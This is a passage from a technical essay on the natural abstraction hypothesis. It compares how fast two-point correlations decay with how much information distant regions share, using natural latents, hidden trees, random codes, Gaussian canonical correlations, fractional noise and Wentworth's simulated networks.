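Researchers in computational mechanics, a theory of prediction and structure in random processes, study the same gap between past and future of a sequence. The excess entropy E is the mutual information between the whole past and the whole future. To find the smallest exact summary of the past, they group all histories that give the same predictions. Each group is a causal state, and the entropy of the causal states is the statistical complexity Cμ. *Computational Mechanics* includes the theorem that E never exceeds Cμ.

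In *Time's Barbed Arrow*, Crutchfield, Ellison and Mahoney (2009) work through a simple case. A machine flips a fair coin and writes 1 or 0. After a 1, it writes another 1. After a 0, it flips again, writes the result, and then writes a 1. In either case, it then starts over. To predict the output as well as possible, an observer must keep track of whether the machine is about to start, make the extra flip, or write the compulsory 1. This takes 1.52 bits on average, but the past and future outputs share only 1.25 bits. The numbers differ because the future output does not always reveal which step the machine had reached.

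Predicting the past from the future takes 1.85 bits, although the shared information is the same in both directions. *How Hidden are Hidden Processes?* (2011) calls the stored information that observations do not reveal, Cμ − E, crypticity. In this example it is small, about 0.28 bits when predicting forwards, but Crutchfield and colleagues point out that E can be arbitrarily small compared with Cμ.

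### Natural latents with finite errors

Natural latents are more demanding than ordinary summaries, and for them the gap closes. Wentworth and Lorell allow each of the two conditions on a natural latent Λ for variables X₁ and X₂ to hold with an error in bits:

- **Mediation:** the error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once Λ is known, I(X₁;X₂|Λ).
- **Redundancy:** the error is the larger of H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing only one of the variables.

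Their main theorem concerns two variables that may each meet only one condition. If Λ is a mediator with error ε_med, and Λ′ is redundant with error ε_red, then

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Any mediator nearly determines any redundant latent. Suppose we know Λ. Learning X₁ as well would determine Λ′ up to ε_red, so we only need to bound how much X₁ adds about Λ′. Since X₂ also determines Λ′ up to ε_red, X₁ adds at most ε_red plus the information it gives about X₂, which is at most ε_med given Λ.

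Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the theorem with two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin of unknown bias. The bias is an exact mediator between the batches. Whether most flips in a batch are heads is nearly redundant, because the two batches usually have the same majority. The redundancy error is 0.058 bits, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, the bias must determine the majority to within 0.12 bits. The majority is a poor mediator, because the batches share about 3.9 bits and about 2.9 of them remain after the majority is known.

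The theorem also has a consequence for size. A constant counts as a mediator, with an error equal to the full shared information. Using it as Λ gives an upper limit on the entropy of any redundant latent, and the mediation condition gives a lower limit for a natural one:

I(X₁;X₂) − ε_med ≤ H(Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂) + 2ε_red.

So where a natural latent with small errors exists, its size in bits is almost exactly the shared information. For the block of a million sites and its surroundings, that size would be at most 58,808 bits plus the error, whatever the decay rate. The erasure chain shares 999 bits but has no such latent, because the first layer does not show whether the message survived, and a blank does not show what the message was.

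Unlike the telephone theorem, these inequalities apply to two particular variables at a finite distance, with calculable errors. This partly answers Soares's objection to theorems about infinite systems. But the inequalities do not guarantee that a natural latent exists, or that it is small when it does.

A natural latent always exists if large enough errors are allowed. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* lists three that exist for any pair: a constant, a copy of X₁ and a copy of X₂. The constant has a mediation error of I(X₁;X₂), and the copies have redundancy errors of H(X₁|X₂) and H(X₂|X₁), respectively. An interesting latent must have much smaller errors than these.

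A weaker, "stochastic" form of redundancy requires only that a second variable add little about Λ once the first is known. The bias of the coin roughly meets this requirement. Neither batch of 1,000 flips determines all its digits, but once one batch is known, the other adds only half a bit about it. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that an approximate stochastic latent always implies an approximate deterministic one, but the proof had a fatal flaw. A computer-checked proof now establishes the result, with a total error at most 96 times as large. For the two batches, this guarantees a latent with a total error of at most 96 bits, which is no help because a constant already achieves 3.9 bits. Numerical experiments suggest that the true factor is close to 2.

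Requiring a single latent for all parts of a system may also be too strict. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which Harwood (2026) explains in detail in *Condensation*, allows a separate latent for each group of variables and favours arrangements in which every group needs as few bits as possible. This selects the shortest description available, which may still be long.

Wentworth and Lorell describe one situation in which a useful latent is likely. If part of a system's state almost certainly stays the same over some period while the rest becomes thoroughly mixed, the conserved part is approximately a natural latent between the beginning and the end. This is the kind of plateau that Chan, Lang and Jenner proposed looking for, and a pure power law does not have one. Slow decay also increases the distance at which a constant summary becomes good enough. If we tolerate an error of 0.005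 bits, two sites need an informative summary up to a distance of about 76 steps on the exponential curve in the first section, and up to 1,000 steps on the power-law curve.

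## Constructed examples in which decay rate and amount of shared information vary independently

The area law limits how much information two regions can share at any decay rate, but it applies only when interactions are short-range. Without that restriction, the decay rate of two-point correlations and the amount of information that blocks share can take almost any combination of values. Simple, exactly solvable models show this. The table gives one model for each of the four combinations in the first section and lists how much information two neighbouring blocks of L sites share in it.

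| Two-point decay | Amount shared | Model | L = 1,000 | L = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Little | A chain of coin copies with a one in ten chance of error | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Fast (zero at every distance) | Much | A random linear code | 1,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| Slow | Little | Flips of a coin of unknown bias | 3.9 bits | 8.9 bits |
| Slow | Much | Randomly paired sites | 14 bits | 448 bits |

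In the chain of coin copies from the first section, each copy depends only on the copy before it, so two neighbouring blocks share exactly as much information as the two copies on either side of their boundary.

### Correlations that never decay

Chen and colleagues give the simplest example of slow decay with little shared information. Their text consists of a single token, chosen at random from a vocabulary of M tokens and repeated L times. Any two tokens share log₂ M bits, as do any two blocks, regardless of distance or block length. For a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, this is 16 bits. The shared information does not decay with distance, but one token is an exact summary of any stretch of the text.

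The coin with a uniformly random bias from the last section is a less extreme case. Any two of its flips match with probability 2/3 and share 0.08 bits. The order of the flips makes no difference, so the first flip shares as much with the millionth as with the second. Longer blocks share more, but the amount grows very slowly:

| Flips in each block | Shared by the blocks (bits) | Sum of the two-point values (bits) |
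|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 2.25 | 817 |
| 1,000 | 3.88 | 81,700 |
| 10,000 | 5.54 | 8,170,000 |

For long blocks, each tenfold increase in length adds about 1.7 bits of shared information, which is half of log₂ 10. L flips determine the bias to within roughly 1/√L, so they can distinguish about √L values of it, and the logarithm of √L is half the logarithm of L. The number of heads is an exact, one-dimensional summary of a block. For 1,000 flips it has about 10 bits of entropy, and it predicts a block a million flips away as well as it predicts the next one.

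### Logarithmic growth and the number of parameters

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, extend this result from one unknown parameter to any number. They study predictive information, which is the mutual information between the last N observations of a process and its entire future. Suppose a process has K unknown real-valued parameters, set at random at the start and then fixed, and that nothing else connects distant observations. Under fairly general conditions, the predictive information for large N is

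(K/2) log₂ N bits,

plus a term that stays bounded. The argument is the same as for the coin. N observations determine each parameter to within roughly 1/√N, so each parameter contributes half of log₂ N. The choice of prior distribution for the parameters affects only the bounded term. K has to be the effective number of parameters, since two parameters that always appear as a sum count as one.

Predictive information can also grow as a power of N. Any positive power of N, however small, eventually exceeds (K/2) log₂ N for every finite K, so no finite number of parameters can account for power-law growth. *Thinking about the brain* (Bialek, 2002) describes these as cases in which no fixed set of parameters controls predictability over long scales. Distinguishing power-law from logarithmic growth can take a lot of data. With K = 10, √N does not overtake 5 log₂ N until N is about 3,400.

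Bialek and colleagues illustrated the possibilities by simulating three chains of a billion spins, which are variables that point either up or down:

- **Constant:** neighbouring spins interacted with a fixed strength. Only the last spin helped to predict the next one, so the predictive information levelled off.
- **Logarithmic:** neighbouring spins interacted with a strength that changed to a new random value every 400,000 spins. Longer stretches gave better estimates of the current strength.
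- **Power law:** distant spins also interacted, with random strengths that were typically weaker at greater distances and changed every 400,000 spins. Longer stretches revealed more and more of the weak interactions.

Hidden parameters and direct long-range interactions can both produce logarithmic growth, so the growth alone does not prove that a process has hidden parameters. Bialek and colleagues argue that the two descriptions can be equivalent. For instance, if all the spins in a magnet influence one another, we can sometimes treat them as responding independently to a common field of unknown strength.

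The predictive information framework also gives a general limit for stationary processes, whose statistics do not change over time. The entropy of N observations is a part proportional to N plus a remainder that grows more slowly than N, and the predictive information equals this remainder. If each observation adds some new randomness, the fraction of the observed information that is relevant to the future therefore falls to zero as N grows. This is a form of abstractability that holds at any decay rate, but it is weak, because it allows the shared information to grow as N to the power 0.99 and does not limit the size of an exact summary.

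### Randomly paired sites

The random pair model of Lu and colleagues has power-law decay and can have either a small or a large amount of shared information. The two sites in each pair hold the same random bit, independent of all other sites. Two sites at distance d are partners with probability C/d^α, where α > 1 and C makes the probabilities for each site sum to one. The model is a variant of the line of matched spins that Wolf and colleagues used to violate the area law.

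For two neighbouring blocks of L sites, each link across the boundary contributes one bit, so the shared information is the number of links. As in the first section, the number of pairs that straddle the boundary grows in step with their distance, so the expected number of links no longer than L is

C × (1 + 2^(1−α) + 3^(1−α) + … + L^(1−α)).

Links longer than L add to the total but do not change how fast it grows. The total grows as L^(2−α) for α between 1 and 2, grows as log L at α = 2, and stays bounded for α above 2. The table lists the number of shared bits for three values of α, first for neighbouring blocks and then for blocks separated by a gap of L sites.

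| α | No gap, L = 1,000 | No gap, L = 1,000,000 | Gap of L, L = 1,000 | Gap of L, L = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 14 | 448 | 2.3 | 74 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.00007 | 0.00000007 |

The columns with a gap are closer to the natural abstraction argument. All three values of α give power-law decay, but if we enlarge the blocks and the gap together, the shared information grows when α = 1.5, stays the same when α = 2 and soon becomes negligible when α = 3. So power-law decay by itself does not imply that distant regions share much information, even when the regions are as wide as the gap between them.

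In this model, the two-point values sum to exactly the information that the blocks share. The list of linked bits is an exact summary of that information and contains nothing extra.

These counts assume that the pairing is fixed and known. In that case, two particular sites share either one bit or nothing, and the power law describes the average over all pairs at a given distance. If each sample instead has a new, hidden pairing, two sites at distance d are partners with probability p = C/d^α and otherwise match only by chance. Their correlation is p, but their mutual information is only about 0.72p² bits, so it falls as d^(−2α).

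Hiding the pairing can also greatly reduce the information the blocks share. Suppose the right block contains the same 1,000 random bits as the left block, but in a different order. If we know the order, the blocks share 1,000 bits. If the order is random and unknown, the left block reveals only how many ones the right block contains, which is about 6 bits of information. A much smaller fraction is lost if each site holds a random 32-bit number, because matching numbers reveal which sites are partners. The blocks then share about 23,500 bits, compared with 32,000 for a known order. The shared information is therefore not guaranteed to grow as L^(2−α) when the pairing is hidden. Lu and colleagues offer the model only to show that power-law correlations and power-law growth can occur together, not as a realistic model of language.

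### Two families of Gaussian variables

Chen and colleagues constructed two families of Gaussian sequences to show that the same two-point decay is compatible with very different amounts of shared information. In both families, the correlation between the first and last variables falls as the same power of the sequence's length. The information shared by the two halves grows as a power of the length in one family and as the logarithm of the length in the other.

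Both families start with four independent Gaussian variables, which a fixed matrix mixes into four correlated ones. Each further layer makes the sequence four times as long. For every position in the old sequence, the construction takes a group of four numbers and mixes them with the same matrix to produce four neighbouring variables in the new sequence. The families differ in where these four numbers come from:

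- **Three-copy family:** three numbers come from three independent copies of the old sequence, and the fourth is new noise.
- **One-copy family:** one number comes from the old sequence, and the other three are new noise.

A final step in each layer adjusts the correlation between adjacent groups.

The mixing is reversible and happens within groups, so it does not change the information shared across a cut in the middle. In the three-copy family, each layer is therefore four times as long as the last and has about three times as much shared information, so shared information grows as L^0.79 (log 3 / log 4 ≈ 0.79). Going from 4 variables to 65,536 multiplies it by roughly 2,000. In the one-copy family, each layer has the previous layer's shared information plus a little more from the final step, so the total grows with the number of layers, which is proportional to log L.

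In both families, each new layer multiplies the correlation between the two ends of the sequence by 5/16. The three copies do not strengthen this correlation, because two of them contribute with opposite signs and cancel. For 65,536 variables, its magnitude is about 0.00007.

However, the match holds only for the two ends. When a layer is added, two variables in the same place in their respective groups of four keep 15/16 of the correlation between the corresponding old positions in the three-copy family, but only 5/16 in the one-copy family. If we average over all places in the groups and ignore the final step, the two-point information falls roughly as distance to the power −0.89 in the three-copy family and −1.68 in the one-copy family. So the family whose halves share more information also has slower average decay. The example shows that the correlation between the ends is a poor guide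 to the shared information, but it does not show this for average two-point decay.

### A hidden tree

A hidden tree illustrates the point about average decay more clearly. Lin and Tegmark proposed such a tree in 2017 to explain slow decay in language. In the simplest version, the root of a binary tree holds a random bit, and each node above the leaves copies its bit to two children. Each copy has the same probability ε of being wrong. After n levels there are 2ⁿ leaves, and an observer sees only the leaves, in a row.

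The correlation between a node and its child is θ = 1 − 2ε. The path between two leaves goes up h levels to their nearest common ancestor and back down, so their correlation is θ^(2h). Such leaves are typically about 2^h places apart, so the correlation is roughly a power of the distance, with exponent −2 log₂(1/θ).

Despite this slow decay, the left and right halves of the row share at most one bit, because they are independent once we know the root. A cut elsewhere can separate more closely related leaves, but the two sides are still independent once we know the nodes on the path from the root down to the cut. There are at most n = log₂ L of these nodes, where L is the number of leaves, so the two sides share at most n bits. For about a million leaves, the limit is 20 bits.

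When θ = 0.8, the average two-point information in the tree model falls roughly as distance to the power −1.29. The random pair model with α = 1.29 has the same decay. However, two neighbouring blocks of 524,288 sites share about 2,600 bits in the random pair model, while the two halves of a tree with the same number of leaves share at most one bit.

The shared information can also be much less than one bit. Whether the leaves still carry information about the root after many levels depends on how accurately values are copied from one level to the next. *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model* (Evans, Kenyon and colleagues, 2000) gives the exact threshold for trees of any shape. In a binary tree, information about the root survives to any depth if 2θ² is greater than 1 and disappears if it is less than 1. The table compares two trees, one on each side of the threshold.

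| | θ = 0.8 | θ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error in each copy | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Leaf correlation falls as distance to the power | −0.64 | −1.47 |
| 2θ² | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Information about the root in all leaves, 10 levels | at least 0.31 bits | at most 0.055 bits |
| Information about the root in all leaves, 20 levels | at least 0.31 bits | at most 0.0021 bits |

A majority vote among the leaves explains the threshold. If we count each leaf as +1 or −1, the root shifts the average total by (2θ)ⁿ in one direction or the other. Independent noise in 2ⁿ leaves would have a typical size of 2^(n/2). The signal outgrows this noise only if 2θ > √2, or equivalently 2θ² > 1. When θ = 0.8, a single leaf at level 20 has 0.0001 bits of information about the root, but the million leaves together have at least 0.31 bits. Evans and colleagues proved that a suitably weighted vote has the same threshold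 as the best possible method. The tree of string lengths in the discussion of the telephone theorem has no threshold, because each cut adds an error without weakening the signal.

At the threshold, the correlation between leaves falls as 1/distance and their mutual information as 1/distance². The exponent 2 also separates growing from bounded information in the random pair model. In both models, if mutual information decays more slowly than this, its sum over pairs grows with the size of the blocks. That growing sum corresponds to real shared information in the random pair model, but in the tree it means only that the leaves retain part of a single bit.

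The condition on 2θ² is exact only when both values of the bit are equally likely to be miscopied. *Reconstruction on Trees* (2001) shows that if the errors are asymmetric or there are many possible symbols, information about the root can sometimes survive below the corresponding threshold. Recovering it may require knowing which leaf holds which value, because counting the values is no longer enough.

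*Information Flow on Trees* (Mossel and Peres, 2003) constructs, for any number of branches b, a noisy channel for which the root of a tree with b branches per node is independent of all the values two levels down. With the same channel on a tree with enough additional branches per node, information about the root survives to every depth. A group of variables can therefore carry no information about the root even though a larger group does.

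### Shared information without pairwise correlation

A linear code takes this to an extreme. Let X be a block of n random bits, and let each bit of a second block Y be the sum modulo 2 of some of the bits of X. The sum modulo 2 is 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd. Here is a code for n = 3:

- Y₁ = X₁ + X₂
- Y₂ = X₂ + X₃
- Y₃ = X₁ + X₂ + X₃

Knowing one bit of X does not help predict any single bit of Y, because at least one other random bit enters each sum. All nine two-point values between X and Y are therefore zero. But the three bits of Y together determine X, so the blocks share three bits. Adding Y₁ and Y₃ gives X₃, adding X₃ to Y₂ gives X₂, and adding X₂ to Y₁ gives X₁.

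For larger codes, we can choose the sums at random, subject only to the condition that Y determines X. A bit of Y then depends on a particular bit of X only if its sum contains that bit and no others. For n = 100, the chance that this happens anywhere among the 10,000 pairs is less than 10⁻²⁵. The bits within each block are also independent of one another, so every two-point value is almost certainly zero, even though the blocks share 100 bits.

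We can also add such a code to any other system by giving each site an extra bit. This leaves the two-point information unchanged, but two chosen blocks of n sites now share n more bits. So no two-point decay curve, however steep, puts an upper limit on how much information blocks share, other than the limit set by their capacity.

The blocks can be any distance apart, so their shared information need not fall with distance, even though there is no pairwise correlation. Two-point measurements therefore cannot establish the decay claim, which is about regions. In lattice models with short-range interactions, the cut bound rules out a code like this between large blocks. Outside such models, an encrypted copy of a file behaves similarly for someone who has the key.

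Measuring small groups instead of pairs would not necessarily help. The table shows the results of looking at the same number of bits from each block of a typical random code with n = 100.

| Bits seen in each block | Shared information (bits) |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0 |
| 60 | 20 |
| 80 | 60 |
| 100 | 100 |

The blocks can share most of their information even when they are noisy. If each bit in both 100-bit blocks has an independent 1% chance of error, the blocks still share at least 83 bits, because the errors in each block have an entropy of about 8 bits and together can remove at most about 16 of the original 100 shared bits.

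## How many numbers a summary needs at a given distance

The constructed examples give shared information in bits, but Wentworth describes good summaries by how many numbers they contain, such as the single angle of a gear. For Gaussian variables, one list of correlations determines both quantities exactly, so we can track how many numbers a summary needs as the distance between two regions grows.

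### Canonical correlations

Let X and Y be two regions of jointly Gaussian variables. *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (Sula and Gastpar, 2019) uses a change of variables that separates what the regions share into independent pieces. The first step replaces the variables in each region with linear combinations that have variance one and are uncorrelated with each other. The second step rotates the two sets so that each combination in X correlates with at most one in Y. Both steps are reversible, so they leave the mutual information unchanged.

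The result is a list of independent pairs, which we can think of as channels between the regions. The correlations of the pairs, ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, are the canonical correlations. Because the channels are independent, their information adds up:

I(X;Y) = −½ Σ log₂(1 − ρᵢ²).

For example, suppose region X contains two thermometers and region Y contains one. All three read the same varying temperature, each with its own error, and the errors vary as much as the temperature does. The average of the two readings in X has a correlation of 0.58 with the reading in Y, while the difference between the two readings in X is uncorrelated with the reading in Y. So there is one channel, which carries 0.29 bits, and the average is an exact one-dimensional summary of X.

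A channel with a correlation of 0.9 carries 1.2 bits, one with 0.5 carries 0.21 bits, one with 0.1 carries 0.007 bits, and one with 0.01 carries 0.00007 bits. An exact linear summary needs one number for every channel with a nonzero correlation. An approximate summary can leave out the weakest channels and lose exactly the bits they carry. No other linear summary of the same dimension keeps more bits.

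### Equal and unequal channels

Three invented pairs of regions show how the dimension can change with distance. Each pair has a million channels, and r is the distance between the regions.

- **Equal exponential:** every channel has correlation exp(−r/ξ), where ξ is the correlation length.
- **Equal power law:** every channel has correlation a/r, where a is a fixed length.
- **Unequal power laws:** the first channel has correlation a/r, the second (a/r)², the third (a/r)³, and so on.

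The table gives the number of channels with a correlation of at least 0.01, followed by the total shared information. Distances are in units of ξ for the exponential and a for the power laws.

| Distance | Equal exponential | Equal power law | Unequal power laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000,000 (13,300 bits) | 1,000,000 (207,500 bits) | 6 (0.27 bits) |
| 5 | 0 (33 bits) | 1,000,000 (29,400 bits) | 2 (0.031 bits) |
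| 10 | 0 (0.0015 bits) | 1,000,000 (7,250 bits) | 2 (0.0073 bits) |
| 50 | 0 (about 10⁻³⁸ bits) | 1,000,000 (289 bits) | 1 (0.0003 bits) |
| 1,000 | 0 (practically none) | 0 (0.7 bits) | 0 (0.0000007 bits) |

With equal channels, the total shared information falls below one bit at about 6.7ξ for exponential decay and about 850a for power-law decay, so slow decay makes a large difference to how far the information reaches. But the number of important channels doesn't shrink gradually in either case, because all the channels fade together.

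A fixed cut-off on the correlation can be misleading when there are many channels. At a distance of 5ξ, every exponential channel has a correlation below 0.01, yet the million channels together still share 33 bits. Fixing the number of bits that the summary may lose is safer. If we allow a loss of one bit, the equal power-law regions need 986,000 numbers at 100a, about 500,000 at 600a (which together carry only one bit) and 113,000 at 800a. By 850a, the summary can be empty. The number needed for the exponential regions collapses in the same way between about 6ξ and 6.7ξ.

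We can also require a summary to keep 99% of the information left at each distance. For regions with equal channels, the summary then needs 990,000 numbers at every distance, however fast the decay. For the regions with unequal power laws, it needs four numbers at 2a and one at 10a.

The strongest channel is the same in both power-law cases, so measuring only that channel would not distinguish a million-dimensional summary from a one-dimensional one. The dimension falls because the channels decay at different rates. Exponential channels with different rates behave similarly. If their correlations are exp(−r/ξ), exp(−2r/ξ), exp(−3r/ξ) and so on, then at 2.3ξ they are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the same values as the unequal power laws at 10a.

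### Long memory with two bits to remember

In many Gaussian processes, correlations decay very slowly but the parts still share little information. A standard example is fractionally differenced noise, in which each value is a new random number plus a weighted sum of all earlier random numbers. The weight of a random number k steps back falls roughly as k^(d−1), where d is a parameter between 0 and ½. Statisticians use models of this type for data with long memory, such as river flows and network traffic.

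The correlation between two values r steps apart falls as r^(−(1−2d)). With d = 0.4, this is r^(−0.2), so the correlation halves only when the distance grows 32-fold. The exact formula in *Statistical Analysis of Autoregressive Fractionally Integrated Moving Average Models* (2012) gives a correlation of 0.67 between neighbouring values and 0.042 between values a million steps apart.

To find what a past and a future of L steps each share, we can add up contributions from pairs of values on either side of the present. Simply adding the two-point information would count the same information many times, as it does for the coin of unknown bias. Dębowski (2011), in *Mixing, Ergodic, and Nonergodic Processes with Rapidly Growing Information between Blocks*, gives an exact formula that avoids this. For each pair, it counts only the information that the two values share once all the values between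 them are known:

I(L) = Σ k·i(k) for k from 1 to L, plus Σ (2L − k)·i(k) for k from L + 1 to 2L − 1.

Here i(k) is the remaining information for a pair k steps apart. The factors k and 2L − k count the pairs at that distance with one member in the past and the other in the future.

For a Gaussian process, i(k) depends on the partial autocorrelation αₖ, which is the correlation left between two values after we account for everything between them. For real-valued variables,

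i(k) = −½ log₂(1 − αₖ²).

Dębowski's version omits the factor ½, which is correct for complex-valued variables but gives twice the right amount for real ones. Inoue, in *AR and MA representation of partial autocorrelation functions, with applications*, gives the partial autocorrelations of fractional noise:

αₖ = d/(k − d).

Correlations fall much faster with distance once the values in between are known. For values a million steps apart, knowing the values between them reduces the correlation from 0.042 to 0.0000004. The distant past contains information about the current slow drift of the process, but the more recent past contains nearly all of that information.

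For large k, each term k·i(k) is close to (d²/2)/k when we measure information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The sum of 1/k up to L is about ln L, so the shared information grows as

(d²/2) ln L nats, or (d²/2) log₂ L bits.

With d = 0.4 and L = 1,000,000, this comes to 1.6 bits. The short distances and the second sum add a constant of about 0.5 bits.

| Steps in each block | Correlation at that distance | Sum of the two-point values (bits) | Shared by the blocks (bits) |
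|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 22,000 | 1.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.042 | 1.4 billion | 2.1 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.011 | 88 trillion | 2.9 |

A different formula, from Li's *Some Notes on Mutual Information Between Past and Future* (2006), confirms the rate of growth. It relates the information shared by an infinite past and an infinite future to the process's spectrum, which describes how its variance is spread over frequencies. If bₖ are the Fourier coefficients of the logarithm of the spectrum, the shared information is ½ Σ k·bₖ² nats. For fractional noise, bₖ = d/k, so the terms are again (d²/2)/k. Feutrill and Roughan's *Differential Entropy Rate Characterisations of Long Range Dependent Processes* (2021) also finds logarithmic growth from Li's formula, but its coefficient is 39% too high. The paper uses an integral's value at k = 1 for every k, although the integral soon settles to a smaller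 value as k increases.

Because ln L has no upper limit, an infinite past and an infinite future share infinitely many bits. Ding and Xiang (2016), in *An entropic characterization of long memory stationary process*, prove this for a process closely related to fractional noise and propose infinite shared information as the definition of long memory. The infinity matters little in practice, because the past and future would each have to be about 6 × 10³⁵ steps long to share ten bits. Each doubling of L adds only 0.08 bits for fractional noise with d = 0.4, compared with half a bit for a process with one unknown parameter.

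The small amount of shared information also limits the number of strong channels. A channel with a correlation of 0.5 carries 0.21 bits, so blocks of a million steps that share 2.1 bits can have at most ten channels that strong. An exact linear summary of the past million steps still needs a million numbers, because none of the canonical correlations is zero. If a gap of a million steps separates the blocks, they share at most 2.2 bits, the amount shared by adjacent blocks of two million steps.

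Correlations alone would have given a poor estimate of the shared information. Li also proved a test based on correlations, and *Multiperiodic Processes* (Dębowski, 2023) summarises it. If the spectrum is continuous and positive, an infinite past and future share a finite amount of information exactly when the sum over k of k times the squared correlation at distance k is finite. Power-law correlations pass this test if they fall faster than 1/distance. The test does not cover fractional noise, because its spectrum is infinite at frequency zero. The sum for fractional noise is infinite, which correctly suggests that the shared information is too, but the sum grows as L^1.6, while the information grows as the logarithm of L.

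Blocks of some Gaussian processes share much more information. Dębowski noted in a 2011 paper that any sequence of numbers between −1 and 1 can serve as partial autocorrelations, so it is easy to construct a process whose shared information grows as a power of L. If the partial autocorrelations have size 0.4/k^0.75 instead of roughly 0.4/k, blocks of a million steps share about 270 bits instead of 2.1, and blocks a hundred times as long share ten times as much.

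### Losing components one at a time

A series of posts from 2026 applies canonical correlations to natural latents. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* explains why two Gaussian variables X and Y have only trivial exact natural latents when all their canonical correlations are below one. An exact latent would have to be a function of X that always equals some function of Y, and only constants satisfy this. Any useful natural latent between such Gaussian regions must therefore allow some error.

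*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* works out the smallest possible errors for a single channel with correlation ρ. Suppose that once we know the latent, the two ends of the channel still have a correlation of τ. The mediation error is the information they still share:

−½ log₂(1 − τ²).

The larger of the two stochastic redundancy errors (what each end adds about the latent once the other is known) is at least

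½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 + τ)).

For ρ = 0.9, the channel carries 1.2 bits. A latent that explains all of the correlation (τ = 0) has a redundancy error of at least 0.46 bits. A constant latent (τ = 0.9) has no redundancy error but explains none of the correlation. The best balance makes both errors 0.18 bits. As ρ approaches one, this balanced error rises towards 0.21 bits, while the channel's information grows without limit. A latent for a strong channel can therefore have small errors relative to the information the channel carries, but the errors add up over many channels. A thousand channels with ρ = 0.9 share about 1,200 bits, and their best balanced latent has two errors of about 183 bits each.

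With channels of different strengths, the latent has to divide its allowed error between them. Sula and Gastpar solved this problem for Gaussian vectors before anyone connected it with natural latents. Their solution sets one cut-off τ for all the channels. The best latent reduces every channel stronger than τ to a remaining correlation of exactly τ, and it ignores every channel weaker than τ. The total mediation error is then

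−½ Σ log₂(1 − min(ρᵢ, τ)²),

and setting this equal to the allowed error determines τ. The number of channels above the cut-off is the dimension of the latent.

*Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* uses this cut-off to predict that a shared concept loses whole components one at a time, instead of blurring, as two observers move apart. The unequal power laws behave this way. With an allowed error of 0.01 bits, the latent loses its third component at a distance of about 2.5a, its second at 3.5a and its last at 8.6a.

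The million equal power-law channels do not fit the prediction. They all stay above the cut-off until about 8,500a, where their total information falls to 0.01 bits and the latent loses all its components at once. The prediction therefore requires correlations that differ between components as well as weaken with distance. Although the dimension falls in steps, each component's contribution to the latent shrinks smoothly to zero before the step, so the claim that concepts do not blur is also a little too strong.

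The introductory post acknowledges that the universe is not even approximately Gaussian and treats the Gaussian model as a simple case in which every quantity has a formula. Its sequel suggests looking for the steps in the representations that neural networks learn.

### Wentworth's random networks

Wentworth tested the size claim on simulated Gaussian systems in 2021. He chose them because the calculations need only standard matrix operations, and because linear Gaussian models should describe many systems with smooth dynamics and little noise, such as a solid object in a heat bath.

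He scattered 50,000 points on a plane and connected neighbouring points in a triangular mesh. Each point held a variable equal to a random weighted sum of the variables that fed into it, plus independent noise. He picked neighbourhoods of roughly 110 points each and calculated the covariance matrix between one neighbourhood and another. An exact linear summary needs as many numbers as this matrix has nonzero singular values.

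For the first pair of neighbourhoods, the largest singular values were about 600,000, 122, 0.19, 0.001 and 0.0002. Wentworth concluded that at most seven were nonzero, and probably only three, with numerical error accounting for the rest. A second pair gave at most eight, and again probably three. Two of the three numbers that summarised the first neighbourhood for one distant neighbourhood were almost the same as two that summarised it for the other, with correlations of about 0.996. This overlap supports the natural abstraction hypothesis's claim that observers in different places need the same summary, which dimension alone does not address.

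In another test, he enlarged one neighbourhood step by step. The number of variables on its boundary grew, but the dimension of the summary stayed flat. This result is much stronger than the cut bound, which allows the summary to grow with the boundary.

Wentworth also varied some of his choices:

- **The graph:** he tried random graphs in which any two points could be connected, so that no point was more than a few steps from another. Summaries then needed 10 to 12 numbers, and different observers needed the same ones less consistently.
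- **The weights:** with small weights, noise destroyed all the information over a distance. With large weights, a single pattern dominated the whole network. He set the weights at the boundary between these two behaviours, where he expected the most interesting results, and argued that a system that abstracts well there should abstract well everywhere.
- **The neighbourhoods:** the method mostly failed when the two neighbourhoods were very close or overlapped. Otherwise, the number of dimensions varied a little from run to run, with two, four or five instead of three.

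In the network with large weights, correlations decay slowly but the summary is small, because one pattern extends across all 50,000 points and one number describes it.

The exact counts are less certain than they look. Wentworth used covariances, whose size depends on the scale of the variables, rather than canonical correlations. In the second pair, the largest singular value was 7.5 × 10¹¹, so the network must have amplified some patterns enormously. He trusted values only down to about a hundred-millionth of the largest, or 7,500 in this case. The fourth and fifth values, 2,239 and 14.6, fell below that limit. But a covariance of 14.6 could mean a correlation near zero or near one, depending on how much the two combinations vary. Some channels he dismissed as numerical error might therefore carry real information. Calculating canonical correlations with higher precision would settle this.

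Wentworth's write-up also does not plot information or dimension against distance, so the experiment does not show whether correlations in these networks decay exponentially or as a power law. Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, a set of slides with the same singular values, concludes only that we can choose regions whose summaries turn out to be low-dimensional. The size claim, however, is about distant regions in general, not just those chosen for this purpose.

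### Two clusters of particles

Gravity is a physical example of slow decay, since the gravitational potential of a mass falls only as 1/distance. Wentworth (2023), in *A quick-and-dirty test for relatively-low-dimensional interaction in an example system*, asked how many numbers are needed to summarise one cluster of particles in order to calculate its potential in another cluster.

His code places 500 particles at random in a unit cube, and 450 more in a second cube shifted by two units along each axis. It calculates how the potential at each of the 450 positions would change if each of the 500 particles moved slightly. This gives a matrix with 450 rows and 1,500 columns, one column for each coordinate of each of the 500 particles. If the potentials depend on the 500 particles only through k numbers, the matrix has at most k nonzero singular values.

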